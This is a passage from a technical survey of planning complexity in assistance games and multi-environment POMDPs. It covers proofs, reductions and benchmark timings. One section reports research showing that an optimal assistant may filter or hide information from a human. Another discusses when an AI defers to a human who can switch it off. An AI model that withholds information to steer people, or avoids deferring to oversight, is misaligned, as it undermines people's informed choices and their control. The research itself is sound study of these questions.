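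A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the action that suits the most remaining values of θ, covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k actions cover. At each step, adding all of the best k actions would eliminate the shortfall, so at least one of them would eliminate 1/k or more of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, leaving at most 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall. After k additions, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is less than 1/e. In the example, the greedy method picks C first and ends up serving five of the six tastes. Feige proved in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e for every k, unless P = NP. The same limit applies to CIRL games, even when they last only two steps.

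The fraction 1 − 1/e also appears when players must learn a code through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human who sees a hidden state of the world and an assistant who sees only the human's actions. Its algorithms run in time polynomial in the numbers of actions and states. Over T rounds, their total reward falls short of 1 − 1/e times that of the best pair of policies in hindsight by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4), or roughly as √T if the players share a string of random bits. In both cases the average shortfall per round approaches zero, so the players can do about 63% as well as the best pair without agreeing on a code in advance.

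### A flag that encodes QSAT

Longer games can be harder than NP-complete problems. One example is a version of the earlier formula game in which θ is the hidden clause, known to the human but not the robot. The robot sets the "there exists" variables, and coin flips visible to both players set the others. After each variable is set, the human may end the game by raising a flag. Raising the flag gives a reward of 1 if the latest value makes the clause true and −1 if it doesn't. All other rewards are 0.

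The state records only the current variable and the value just assigned to it, if any. For n variables, the game has 3n + 1 states, two human actions and 2n steps. The hidden clause affects the reward but not the transitions.

If the formula is true, the robot can set the variables so that every clause becomes true, however the coins land. The human raises the flag as soon as her clause is true, and the players always earn 1.

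If the formula is false, the argument from the earlier formula games applies, because until the flag goes up the robot has seen only the results of the coin flips. With m clauses and u coin flips, the hidden clause stays false with probability at least 1/(m · 2ᵘ), and the players then earn at most 0. The best expected total is therefore 1 exactly when the formula is true, which makes CIRL games PSPACE-hard. Since they are also in PSPACE, they are PSPACE-complete.

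The human knows the clause from the start and wants to help, but the only signal she can send ends the game. In the version of the three-clause example where the robot sets z before the coin flip sets y, the best expected total is 5/6, the same as when the human follows a fixed policy.

As in the other formula games, the difference in value may be tiny. With 50 clauses and 20 coin flips, the bound guarantees a loss of only about 0.00000002 when the formula is false. The flag game therefore shows only that exact planning is hard, whereas the coverage problem also limits how good an approximation can be.

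### How much the human can say

Both lower bounds depend on restricting what the human can tell the robot. If she could tell it θ before the first step without penalty, the two players would face an ordinary MDP whose actions are the pairs (h, r), which they could solve in polynomial time. In the robot cook example, this would take only a third button. In the flag game with 50 clauses, it would take six yes-or-no signals at the start, also without penalty.

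Naming θ can take much longer when there are many possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*'s environment, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ reward parameters, it would take about 1,330 yes-or-no signals. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proved a lower bound on communication for the more general problem of getting N agents to agree to within ε on M objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they exchange grows at least in proportion to M · N² · log(1/ε). For one human and one AI system, twice as many objectives require about twice as much communication. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi emphasises that no amount of computing power or rationality can remove this overhead.

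However, agreement is a stricter requirement than good assistance. Identifying one of six tastes takes three yes-or-no signals, but the robot cook can always serve a suitable dish after one button press. A lower bound for agreement therefore doesn't directly limit how much reward the players in a CIRL game can earn.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) considers communication from a more capable AI system to a less capable human. It derives a minimum rate that increases with the gap between their capacities, but the theory doesn't give that rate for any actual AI and human.

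### When the human sees only part of the state

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the human knows θ but both players see only part of the state. These games are as general as decentralised POMDPs with two agents, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard. The problem is equally hard when there is only one possible θ, so the hardness doesn't come from hiding the reward.

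The coordinator no longer helps much, because each player's private information grows over time. If the human privately receives one of two observations at each step, she may have any of 1,024 private histories after ten steps. With ten reward parameters, a rule for her next action has to list 10,240 cases, and the list doubles with each step. Depth-first search can't store one such rule in polynomial memory. Malik and colleagues' backup fails too, because it assumes the human knows the whole state.

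Emmons and colleagues also show that an optimal assistant may hide information from the human. In their example, a person asks for a list of a software package's available versions. An assistant can remove entries from the list but can't send messages, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that the person picks a version that works.

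When the assistant removes an entry, a person who knows its policy learns from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't make the human's observations less informative. If the assistant has no private information, it also never needs to take an individual action that hides something.

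This result assumes that the human plays optimally. Suppose she instead makes random errors, more often when two options are close in value. She must choose between two command-line flags, the worse worth 0 and the better worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better flag, whose expected value is then 4. In the error model that Emmons and colleagues use, she picks each flag with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value. She earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should show her the summary.

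*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines when an AI system should defer to a human who can switch it off. The system should always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and it has no reason to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Surprisingly, in some games where each knows something the other doesn't, the system defers less when the human learns more.

These games would be easier to solve if the players could tell each other everything they see at every step. They could then plan as a single agent with both sets of observations, and the problem would be back in PSPACE. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with an unlimited channel to the human has no need to hide anything from a human who plays optimally. They caution that communication takes time and effort, and that a human and an AI system may not always understand each other.

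## Optimising for the worst reward parameter

Every result so far assumes that the agent knows a prior over θ, but sometimes nobody can supply one. The manager protecting the Gouldian finch, for example, had models from four experts and may have had no basis for saying how likely each was to be right. A cautious planner can instead judge a policy by its expected total reward under the least favourable θ. If V(π, θ) is the expected total of policy π when the parameter is θ, the aim is to find the policy that achieves

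max over π of [ min over θ of V(π, θ) ].

A finite set of candidate models with no prior is a multi-environment MDP, or a multi-environment POMDP if the agent can't see the full state. The true model stays fixed. When the reward is hidden, each value of the reward parameter θ is one environment.

### Why randomising helps

Suppose the tea-or-coffee assistant can't ask its question. Serving tea earns 1 from a tea drinker and 0 from a coffee drinker, so its guaranteed reward is 0, and the same is true of serving coffee. An assistant that flips a fair coin earns 1/2 on average from either person. Randomising never helps when the prior is known, but a mixture of two policies can have a higher worst-case reward than either one alone. The guarantee requires that θ doesn't depend on how the coin lands, and each person still gets the wrong drink half the time.

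The best mixture may even consist of actions that an agent who knew θ would never choose. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two environments and four actions. Mixing the best action for each environment guarantees 0.5, while mixing the other two actions guarantees 0.75.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the highest reward an agent can guarantee equals the best expected reward under the least favourable prior. For the assistant, the best expected reward is b or 1 − b, whichever is larger, where b is the probability of tea. This is lowest at b = 1/2, where it equals the coin flipper's guarantee. However, a policy can be optimal under the least favourable prior without achieving the highest guarantee. Always serving tea is also optimal at b = 1/2, but its guaranteed reward is 0.

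If the assistant can ask its question and the answer is correct 80% of the time, asking first earns 0.6 from either person. This beats the coin flip, so an assistant that plans for the worst case should ask. Under the earlier prior, by contrast, asking and guessing were equally good.

### A linear program for the case without signals

Assume again that the agent sees the state and that θ affects only the reward, which the agent doesn't see. A policy then visits each state equally often whatever θ is. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. The best guarantee is the largest v for which some non-negative numbers xₜ(s, a) satisfy

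Σ x₀(s, a) = P(s₀ = s) for every s, summing over a,

Σ xₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ xₜ(s, a) · T(s, a, s′) for every s′ and every t before the last step, summing over a on the left and over s and a on the right,

Σ xₜ(s, a) · R(s, a, θ) ≥ v for every θ, summing over t, s and a.

The equations require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it. Every policy produces frequencies that satisfy them, and any such frequencies come from a policy. That policy takes action a in state s at step t with probability xₜ(s, a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s, a′) over all actions a′. All the conditions are linear, so the problem is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. For the office robot with 20 steps and ten values of θ, the program has 56,000 frequencies, 8,000 equations and ten inequalities for the reward.

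The solution needs little randomness. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and counting the conditions that hold with equality at a corner shows that the agent randomises between two actions in at most |Θ| − 1 combinations of state and step, or among more actions in fewer combinations. For the office robot, that is at most nine of the 8,000 combinations.

The method also works for some infinite sets of rewards. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* uses linear constraints to define the set of possible rewards as a polytope, a region with flat sides. The constraints may come from an expert's bounds, a user's answers to questions or observed behaviour. For fixed frequencies, finding the worst reward in a polytope is also a linear program. Replacing this program with its dual, an equivalent program that maximises instead of minimising,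 combines both steps into a single linear program of polynomial size.

### Regret, percentiles and deterministic policies

Planning for the lowest reward gives a lot of weight to people who are hard to please. Suppose the right drink earns 1 from a tea drinker but only 0.2 from a coffee drinker, and the wrong drink earns 0. To maximise the lowest average reward it could get, an assistant that can't ask should serve coffee five times out of six, which earns 1/6 on average from either person.

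An alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, the most the agent can lose by not knowing θ. The assistant should then serve tea five times out of six. Its regret is 1/6 with either person, whereas always serving coffee has a regret of 1 with a tea drinker.

If Θ is a short list, minimising regret is no harder than maximising the guarantee. Value iteration finds the best possible total for each θ, and the linear program then minimises the largest shortfall. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising regret over a polytope of rewards is NP-hard. It is hard because the reward with the highest regret lies at a corner of the polytope, and there may be exponentially many corners.

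A short reduction shows how this can encode a formula. It starts from a variant of satisfiability, also NP-complete, in which every clause has three parts and needs at least one true part and one false part. The agent sets n variables, one per step. Setting variable i to true earns pᵢ and setting it to false earns 1 − pᵢ, where p₁ to pₙ are hidden numbers between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "x or not y or z", the polytope includes the constraint

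1 ≤ pₓ + (1 − p_y) + p_z ≤ 2.

An agent that knows the numbers earns the larger of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ at each step. It earns n in total only if every number is 0 or 1, and the numbers then solve the formula. An agent that flips a coin at every step earns n/2 on average whatever the numbers are, so its worst-case regret is n/2 if a solution exists and less otherwise.

No policy has a lower worst-case regret than flipping a coin at every step. Replacing every pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ leaves the polytope unchanged, so a policy has the same worst-case regret as its mirror image, which swaps true and false. An equal mixture of the two has at most that worst-case regret, and it earns the same reward as the coin-flipping policy. Anyone who can compute the lowest worst-case regret can therefore tell whether the formula has a solution.

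A percentile criterion is less strict than a worst-case one. It asks for a policy that does well on reward parameters that together hold, say, 95% of the prior probability. If the prior gives tea a probability of 0.6, always serving tea earns 1 from 60% of people. If the assistant has to cover 61%, it can't ignore either group, and the most it can guarantee is 1/2. Delage and Mannor studied this kind of objective in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) credits them with showing that it is NP-hard to optimise.

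That result concerns MDPs with uncertain parameters in general, but the problem is also NP-hard when only the reward is hidden and there are no signals. Suppose an agent sets the n variables of a formula with m clauses. For each variable, one θ pays 1 for setting it to true and another pays 1 for setting it to false. For each clause, one θ pays 1 every time a value makes part of the clause true. The agent has to earn at least 1 on average under n + m of the 2n + m parameters. It can satisfy at most one of the two parameters for each variable, and only by setting that variable the same way every time. It therefore reaches n + m only if the formula is satisfiable. (This reduction is a derivation, not a published theorem.)

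Percentiles are easier to optimise if the rewards have a joint normal distribution. The total reward for fixed frequencies is then normal too, and its fifth percentile is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. This percentile is concave in the frequencies, so standard convex optimisation can maximise it efficiently.

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the worst-case problem hard. Suppose an assistant serves the same person three times, and the right drink is worth 5, then 4, then 2. The best deterministic plan serves one drink first and the other twice, which guarantees 5. An assistant that randomises only over the last drink can guarantee an expected 5.5, half the total. With more servings, deciding whether a deterministic plan can guarantee half the total means deciding whether the values split into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete.

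Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found a similar contrast in a model where the parameters of only a limited number of states can differ from their expected values. If only the rewards are uncertain, the best randomised policy is easy to compute, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even if just one terminal reward may change.

### Environments, starting states and rewards

The linear program fails once the agent receives signals, because how often the agent visits each state may then depend on θ. The general model for this case is the multi-environment POMDP, which has several equivalent forms.

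*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) showed that a set of environments is equivalent to a single POMDP in which an adversary chooses the initial belief. The conversion adds the environment's index to the state, just as θ is added to s in (s, θ), so choosing where to start means choosing an environment. The reverse conversion turns each possible starting state into an environment.

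Brice and colleagues list a third equivalent form, a POMDP with several reward functions, and credit the 2025 paper. That paper's construction for environments with shared transitions also lets the observations differ, and its state space grows from |S| to |S|ⁿ for n environments. A smaller construction supports the equivalence with several reward functions alone. Draw a number i from 1 to n at random and hide it in the state, then run environment i. Let reward function j pay n times the usual reward if i = j and nothing otherwise. Since i = j with probability 1/n, a policy's expected total under reward function j is exactly its value in environment j. (This construction is a derivation.)

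The linear program solves problems with several reward functions in polynomial time, but it needs a fully visible state. Here the number i is part of the state and is hidden, so the two results don't conflict.

A hidden reward parameter with signals fits the model directly, with one environment for each θ. The adversary chooses θ once, before the first step. Letting it choose again at every step, as in the robust models that Latha and colleagues study, would be too pessimistic for a fixed preference. If a person's taste could change after they answered, asking would be useless, and the assistant could guarantee only 1/2 instead of the 0.8 it gets from a truthful answer. A CIRL game doesn't fit the model, because the human's policy is part of the plan, not the environment.

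### Why n policies are enough

Brice and colleagues proved that the threshold problem for multi-environment POMDPs with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. Planning for the worst environment is therefore in the same complexity class as planning with a known prior.

The difficulty is to show that polynomial memory is enough. With a known prior, depth-first search keeps the best total at each node. Without a prior, there is no single best total, because one continuation may be better in the first environment and another in the second. A deterministic policy has n expected totals, one for each of the n environments, which together form a point in n-dimensional space. The point for a randomised policy is a weighted average of the points for the deterministic policies it mixes.

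Carathéodory's theorem says that any such average in n dimensions needs at most n + 1 of the original points. In two dimensions, for example, every point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. Here n points are enough, because raising the smallest coordinate as far as possible always leads to the boundary of the shape that the n + 1 points span, and any point on a face of that shape is an average of at most n of them. So if any policy guarantees a given total, some mixture of at most n deterministic policies guarantees it too. The tea-or-coffee assistant that cannot ask a question needs a mixture of exactly two policies.

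Even one deterministic policy may be too long to write down, so Brice and colleagues use an algorithm that guesses the policy as it searches:

1. At each history, it guesses an action and then visits the possible observations one at a time.
2. It keeps a separate belief for each environment and discards an environment once an observation rules it out.
3. When it has finished with a branch, it keeps only the branch's n expected totals and erases the actions.
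4. It repeats the search n times to get n points, then checks with a linear program whether some mixture reaches the threshold in every environment.

The expected totals have polynomially many digits, so the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, an algorithm that doesn't guess can solve the same problem using at most about the square of that memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

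The minimax theorem offers another route to the same result. If the agent can't guarantee the threshold, some prior keeps even the best policy below it, and there is always such a prior with polynomially many digits. An algorithm can guess it and run the ordinary depth-first search. (This argument is a derivation.)

The published hardness proof uses the case n = 1, an ordinary POMDP with no uncertainty about θ, so it doesn't show that planning for the worst hidden reward is hard. We can show this with the hidden-goal game in which a person nods when their clause is true. Its reward is never more than 1, so a policy averages 1 over all clauses exactly when it earns 1 for every clause. At a threshold of 1, the worst-case problem therefore has the same answer as the problem with a prior, and it is PSPACE-complete even though θ affects only the reward and the person's actions.

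### Comparison with the earlier algorithm

For practical use, Brice and colleagues wrote an algorithm that stores, for each remaining horizon, every point except those that another point matches or beats in every environment. They compared it with Bovy and colleagues' 2025 program, which alternates between finding the least favourable initial belief and improving its plans for that belief.

One of the test problems is RockSample, in which a rover on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. The rover can check a rock from a distance, but less reliably the further away it is. The set of good rocks is effectively a hidden reward parameter. With seven rocks, four of them good, this parameter has 35 possible values. The other problems involve a robot that doesn't know its position and an approaching aircraft that may be hostile.

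| Problem | Environments | Horizon | 2025 program | 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 3 × 3 grid, 2 rocks | 2 | 4 | 1.7 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| RockSample, 6 × 6 grid, 2 rocks | 2 | 6 | 43 seconds | 19 seconds |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 grid, 2 rocks | 2 | 7 | Over an hour | 154 seconds |
| RockSample, 3 × 3 grid, 7 rocks (4 good) | 35 | 5 | Over an hour | 784 seconds |
| Robot navigation, CIT map | 2 | 2 | 304 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
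| Robot navigation, CIT map | 2 | 6 | Over an hour | 914 seconds |
| Aircraft identification | 3 | 3 | 214 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Where both methods finished, the new one was about 14,500 times as fast on average, though the speed-up in the table varies from about 2 to about 14,000. The earlier program was at a disadvantage because its designers had optimised it for infinite horizons with discounted rewards. Brice and colleagues set its error tolerance to zero to match their exact method, but report that a looser tolerance made almost no difference to its running time.

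The length of the horizon limits the new algorithm more than the number of states or environments does, and the longest horizon it solved was seven steps. In the 2025 experiments, which used discounted rewards, however, planning time rose steeply with the number of environments. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, planning for the worst case across two environments took about twice as long as solving them separately. It took 18 times as long with three environments and 65 times as long with four. The resulting policies did almost as well as policies designed for a single environment, and much better than a policy designed for the wrong one.

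### Closure under hidden mixtures

Only some restricted classes of POMDPs stay easier to solve when there are several environments. Bovy and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difference by whether a class is closed under hidden mixtures, meaning that secretly picking one of its models at random always produces a model in the same class.

Blind MDPs are closed, because the agent still observes nothing when the model is unknown. POMDPs with deterministic transitions and observations are also closed, because the random choice of model can be treated as a random starting state. By the minimax theorem, the best worst-case policy mixes at most n policies, each optimal for some hidden mixture. In both classes these policies are short enough to write down, so an algorithm can guess n of them and find the right proportions with a linear program. Worst-case planning therefore remains NP-complete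 in both classes. The same holds for an assistant when each of its questions has only one possible answer for each θ.

Fully visible MDPs are not closed under hidden mixtures. A hidden mixture of MDPs is a latent MDP, and planning in latent MDPs is PSPACE-complete. But if the MDPs differ only in rewards that the agent doesn't see, their hidden mixture has the same optimal policies as the mean-reward MDP. This is why worst-case planning without signals stays easy.

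Planning is PSPACE-hard even if the environments have the same states, transitions and rewards and differ only in the labels that identify the states. The proof uses the formula game. In the three-clause example, every state gets a label that is red, green or blue, with one colour for each clause:

| Environment | (x or y) | (not y or z) | (y or not z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Green | Blue |
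| 2 | Green | Blue | Red |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Within any one environment, the label identifies the state. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't tell which clause a red label stands for, and each clause is red in one of the three environments. To avoid losing in any of them, the agent's responses to red labels must satisfy every clause, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. The labels also show whether the clause is already true, but this doesn't help, for the same reason the visible flag doesn't help in the hidden-goal game. If the agent treats the labels as its states, the environment affects where actions lead as well as their rewards, so more than the reward is hidden.

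Bovy and colleagues proved the same hardness when the environments differ only in how likely each state is to be revealed. In their game, the agent has to guess a coin flip after each variable is set. In environment i, it is likely to see the coin only if the variable's new value makes that environment's clause true. If every state in an environment is equally likely to be revealed, the problem drops to NP. Seeing the state more often can't hurt the agent, so it only has to plan for the environment with the lowest probability of revealing it.

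### Policies without memory

A time-dependent memoryless policy chooses each action based only on the latest observation and the current time. In a single POMDP, randomising doesn't improve such policies, so the threshold problem is in NP. With several environments the agent may need to randomise, but without memory it can't coordinate its random choices at different steps.

Suppose an assistant serves a drink in the morning and another in the afternoon, and can't remember or see what it served in the morning. One kind of person is satisfied only if both drinks are tea, another only needs coffee in the morning, and a third only needs coffee in the afternoon. An assistant with memory can flip one coin and serve either tea twice or coffee twice, which satisfies each kind of person with probability 1/2. Without memory, it serves tea with probability p in the morning and q in the afternoon, and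 its guarantee is the smallest of

p · q, 1 − p and 1 − q.

The best choice is p = q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which guarantees about 0.382. This probability is irrational, so an algorithm can't guess it and write it down as a fraction.

Bovy and colleagues proved that finding such policies is complete for ∃ℝ, the class based on the existential theory of the reals. Membership is straightforward, because polynomial equations with the action probabilities as unknowns describe how the state probabilities change from step to step in each environment. The hardness proof starts from a game in which two team members play against an opponent and can't coordinate their random choices. It turns the team members into two time steps of the same agent and the opponent's choices into environments. The result holds for blind agents and, with some extra relabelled environments, for fully visible MDPs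 with deterministic transitions.

It doesn't apply when the state is visible and only the reward depends on θ. The linear program then finds a memoryless policy that is the best of all policies. The trouble in the two-drinks example arises because the reward depends on a morning drink the assistant can't see.

More memory can make planning easier. A blind agent with n environments and at least n memory states can pick one of n action sequences at random at the start and remember its choice. This is as good as unlimited memory, so the problem is NP-complete. If the number of memory states can be as low as cn, for some constant c < 1, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete again. When the agent receives observations, n memory states are no longer enough to make planning easier, because the agent may need all of them to remember what it has seen. Whether more memory would be enough is an open problem.

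## Infinite horizons and undecidability

A household assistant may run indefinitely, and the sum of its rewards over an infinite horizon can be infinite. Planners therefore usually score its policy in one of two ways. They either discount later rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step, or ignore the rewards along the way and maximise the probability of ever reaching a target, such as a state in which the person has the right drink.

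*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can decide the threshold problem for every infinite-horizon POMDP, with or without discounting. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports the same result for long-run average reward. This limit doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, whereas PSPACE-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ PSPACE.

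### From automata to POMDPs

The proof builds on probabilistic finite automata, which Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with probability above a given threshold, and no algorithm solves it in every case.

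Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, describe a probabilistic automaton as a POMDP whose signals carry no information. The letters are the agent's actions, and the automaton's state is the hidden state. An extra action, "stop", leads to the target from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other. Because the agent learns nothing as it acts, choosing a policy means choosing a word or a random mixture of words, and a mixture can't do better than the best word in it. The agent can therefore reach the target with more than a given probability exactly when the automaton accepts some word with more than that probability.

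The emptiness problem is undecidable because an automaton can use coin flips to check whether a program halts. Any program can be rewritten as a list of instructions that raise or lower two counters by one and test whether they are zero. To prove its claim that a program halts, the agent writes out a log of the run, with each counter value written as a row of marks. The automaton can check the instructions, but it can't count the marks, because its memory is finite and the rows can be arbitrarily long.

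It can still compare two rows. Suppose rows of n and m marks should have the same length. In test A, the automaton picks one of the rows at random and flips two coins for each mark in it. In test B, it flips one coin for each mark in both rows. The probability that every coin lands heads is

(4⁻ⁿ + 4⁻ᵐ) / 2 in test A and 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ in test B.

These are equal if n = m. Otherwise, A is at least 5/4 times as likely as B to produce only heads.

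For each log, the automaton picks test A or B with a fair coin and applies it to every pair of rows that should match. Some coin almost always lands tails, and the automaton then ignores the log, so the agent has to write the log out many times. The automaton accepts if the first log without any tails came from test B. If the program halts, the agent can keep repeating a correct log, and the probability of acceptance approaches 1/2. If the program never halts, every log contains an error, and the probability is at most 4/9. An algorithm that could tell whether any word has an acceptance probability above 0.47 would therefore solve the halting problem. (This simplifies an argument that Condon and Lipton published in 1989.)

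Flipping more coins widens the gap between the halting and non-halting cases. Suppose the automaton flips four coins wherever it used to flip one, waits for two logs without tails and accepts if at least one came from test B. The probability then approaches 3/4 if the program halts and is at most 0.21 if it doesn't. So no algorithm can even roughly estimate the best probability in general. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state this result by saying that no algorithm can tell a value above 2/3 from one below 1/3.

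Discounting makes long words worth less, so the reduction needs different payoffs. One option is to let stopping pay 53 in an accepting state and −47 in any other. If the automaton accepts a word of t letters with probability p, the agent's expected total is γᵗ · (100p − 47), which is positive exactly when p is above 0.47. An agent that never stops earns 0. It can therefore earn more than 0 exactly when the program halts. (The question has to be whether the agent can earn more than 0, since it can always earn exactly 0.)

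The agent in this proof observes nothing, although blind planning is only NP-complete over a finite horizon.

### What discounting still allows

An agent with discounted rewards can ignore the distant future at a small loss. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, everything after the first T steps is worth at most

γᵀ · R_max / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the true value can be as high as 20. To get within 0.1 of it, the planner can truncate the problem and solve it as a finite-horizon POMDP, which requires T = 104 steps. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 45 more steps. With γ = 0.99, getting within 0.1 takes 688 steps. Brice and colleagues mention this use of truncation as one reason to study finite horizons.

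If γ is fixed, T grows only in proportion to the number of digits of precision, so polynomial memory is enough to approximate the value. The running time of depth-first search still grows exponentially with T.

Repeating the calculation with longer and longer horizons settles every threshold question except a tie. If the value is 3.2 and the threshold is 3, estimating the value to within 0.1 is enough to tell them apart. If the two are equal, the estimates keep approaching the threshold, and the planner can never rule out a small difference. In the automaton game with γ = 0.95, the agent earns at most about 1.6 × 10⁻²² from a program whose shortest successful word has 1,000 letters. No algorithm can bound the length of the shortest word in advance for every program, so no fixed precision is always enough.

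Without discounting, there is no such bound on what happens after step T, because reaching the target late counts as much as reaching it early.

### When the hidden part never changes

The automaton's state is hidden and keeps changing, so the agent can't gradually work out what it is. When only the reward parameter θ is hidden, the automaton's state would be visible if stored in s and fixed if stored in θ, so the proof doesn't carry over.

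If no signal depends on θ, the threshold problem is also easy over an infinite horizon, because the mean-reward theorem reduces it to a discounted MDP, which linear programming solves exactly in polynomial time.

With signals, undiscounted values can at least be approximated. Fijalkow and colleagues proved this for posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state of such a POMDP, it knows every later state. A POMDP with state (s, θ) is posterior-deterministic whenever the agent sees s. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study latent MDPs directly and prove that, conversely, any POMDP in which a known state stays known can be rewritten as a latent MDP, though the latent MDP may be exponentially larger.

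In both papers, the planner maximises the probability of success instead of a sum of rewards. This covers an assistant that earns a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, because its last action can be modelled as leading to the target with a probability equal to that reward.

Bordais and Raskin's algorithm relies on the model being fixed, so that evidence about it accumulates. It tracks the actions whose outcomes have different probabilities under different candidate models. After enough of these actions, the belief in some candidate is very likely to be close to 0. Dropping a candidate with probability ε changes the best achievable probability by at most ε, so the algorithm drops it and continues with the rest. When one candidate is left, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

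Suppose the tea-or-coffee assistant can ask any number of questions without penalty, and each answer is independently correct 80% of the time. Each "tea" answer multiplies the odds of tea by 4, and each "coffee" answer divides them by 4. Once one drink is four answers ahead, the assistant is more than 99% sure, so ignoring the other drink lowers the expected reward by less than 0.01.

Almost identical candidates take much longer to tell apart, which affects how much memory Bordais and Raskin's algorithm needs. It solves the gap problem, in which the answer must be yes if the best probability is at least α, must be no if it is at most α − ε, and can be either in between. The algorithm uses polynomial memory if the model's probabilities are written in unary and exponential memory if they are written in binary. Even with two candidates and unary probabilities, the problem has no polynomial-time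 algorithm unless P = NP.

### Certain and almost certain success

Earlier work on these models mostly judged a policy by its worst environment. Raskin and Sankur (2014) introduced the models in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* and concentrated on two environments. They showed that an agent may need infinite memory, because some infinite-memory policies are more likely to succeed in both environments than any finite-memory policy.

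*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to any number of environments. A parity objective gives each state a whole number and counts a run as successful if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. This can express goals such as reaching a target, returning to a charging station again and again forever, or eventually staying out of a room.

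Two card games from that paper show how success with probability 1 differs from success with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In one, someone removes a card from a deck of 52. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1. In the other, someone adds a second copy of a card, and the player must name the duplicate. The card that appears most often is probably the duplicate, and more draws make this more likely, but the player can never be certain.

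Chatterjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agent can get its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, and takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. The same question is undecidable for general POMDPs. They also gave an algorithm for the gap problem for the worst environment, but it uses doubly exponential memory.

Bordais and Raskin reduced this to the amounts of memory needed for a known prior. They showed that the minimax theorem still applies to these objectives, so an algorithm can search a fine grid for the least favourable prior. As long as the prior gives every environment a positive probability, the exact probabilities don't affect whether the agent can reach 1 or get arbitrarily close to it.

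### The exact threshold for a fixed parameter

These results give no exact method for deciding whether a discounted total can exceed a threshold when the only hidden part is a fixed parameter, and whether such a method exists appears to be an open question. The undecidability proof doesn't apply to this case, but truncation still can't settle ties between the best achievable total and the threshold.

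The exact question is decidable when the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, because the belief MDP is then an ordinary finite MDP. This is the case if each θ allows only one answer to each question. It is also the case for a CIRL game with a human who plans optimally, since each of her actions only rules out some values of θ. (Both are derivations.)

Noisy signals can lead to infinitely many beliefs, and the value may then not even be a fraction. Suppose a person always wants tea or always wants coffee, with equal probability. The assistant serves one drink a day forever and earns 1 whenever it is right, but doesn't see this reward. After each drink, the person drops a hint that is correct 80% of the time. The assistant should serve whichever drink has had more hints. Adding up its chances of being right on each day gives

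V = [ 1/2 + 0.3γ / √(1 − 0.64γ²) ] / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95, this value is irrational and about 18.77, compared with 20 for an assistant that knows θ. Because the value has a simple formula, a computer can compare it exactly with any threshold. If the hints depended on what the assistant did, there might be no such formula.

### POMDPs that reveal their state

Planning also becomes decidable for many infinite-horizon objectives in revealing POMDPs, where the agent always has some chance of learning the exact state. Belly and colleagues, who call these POMDPs strongly revealing, showed that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether an agent can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revealing POMDPs* that the best probability of satisfying such an objective can be approximated in exponential time, and that an agent that can get this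 probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also reach 1.

| What is hidden | Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | Approximating the best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
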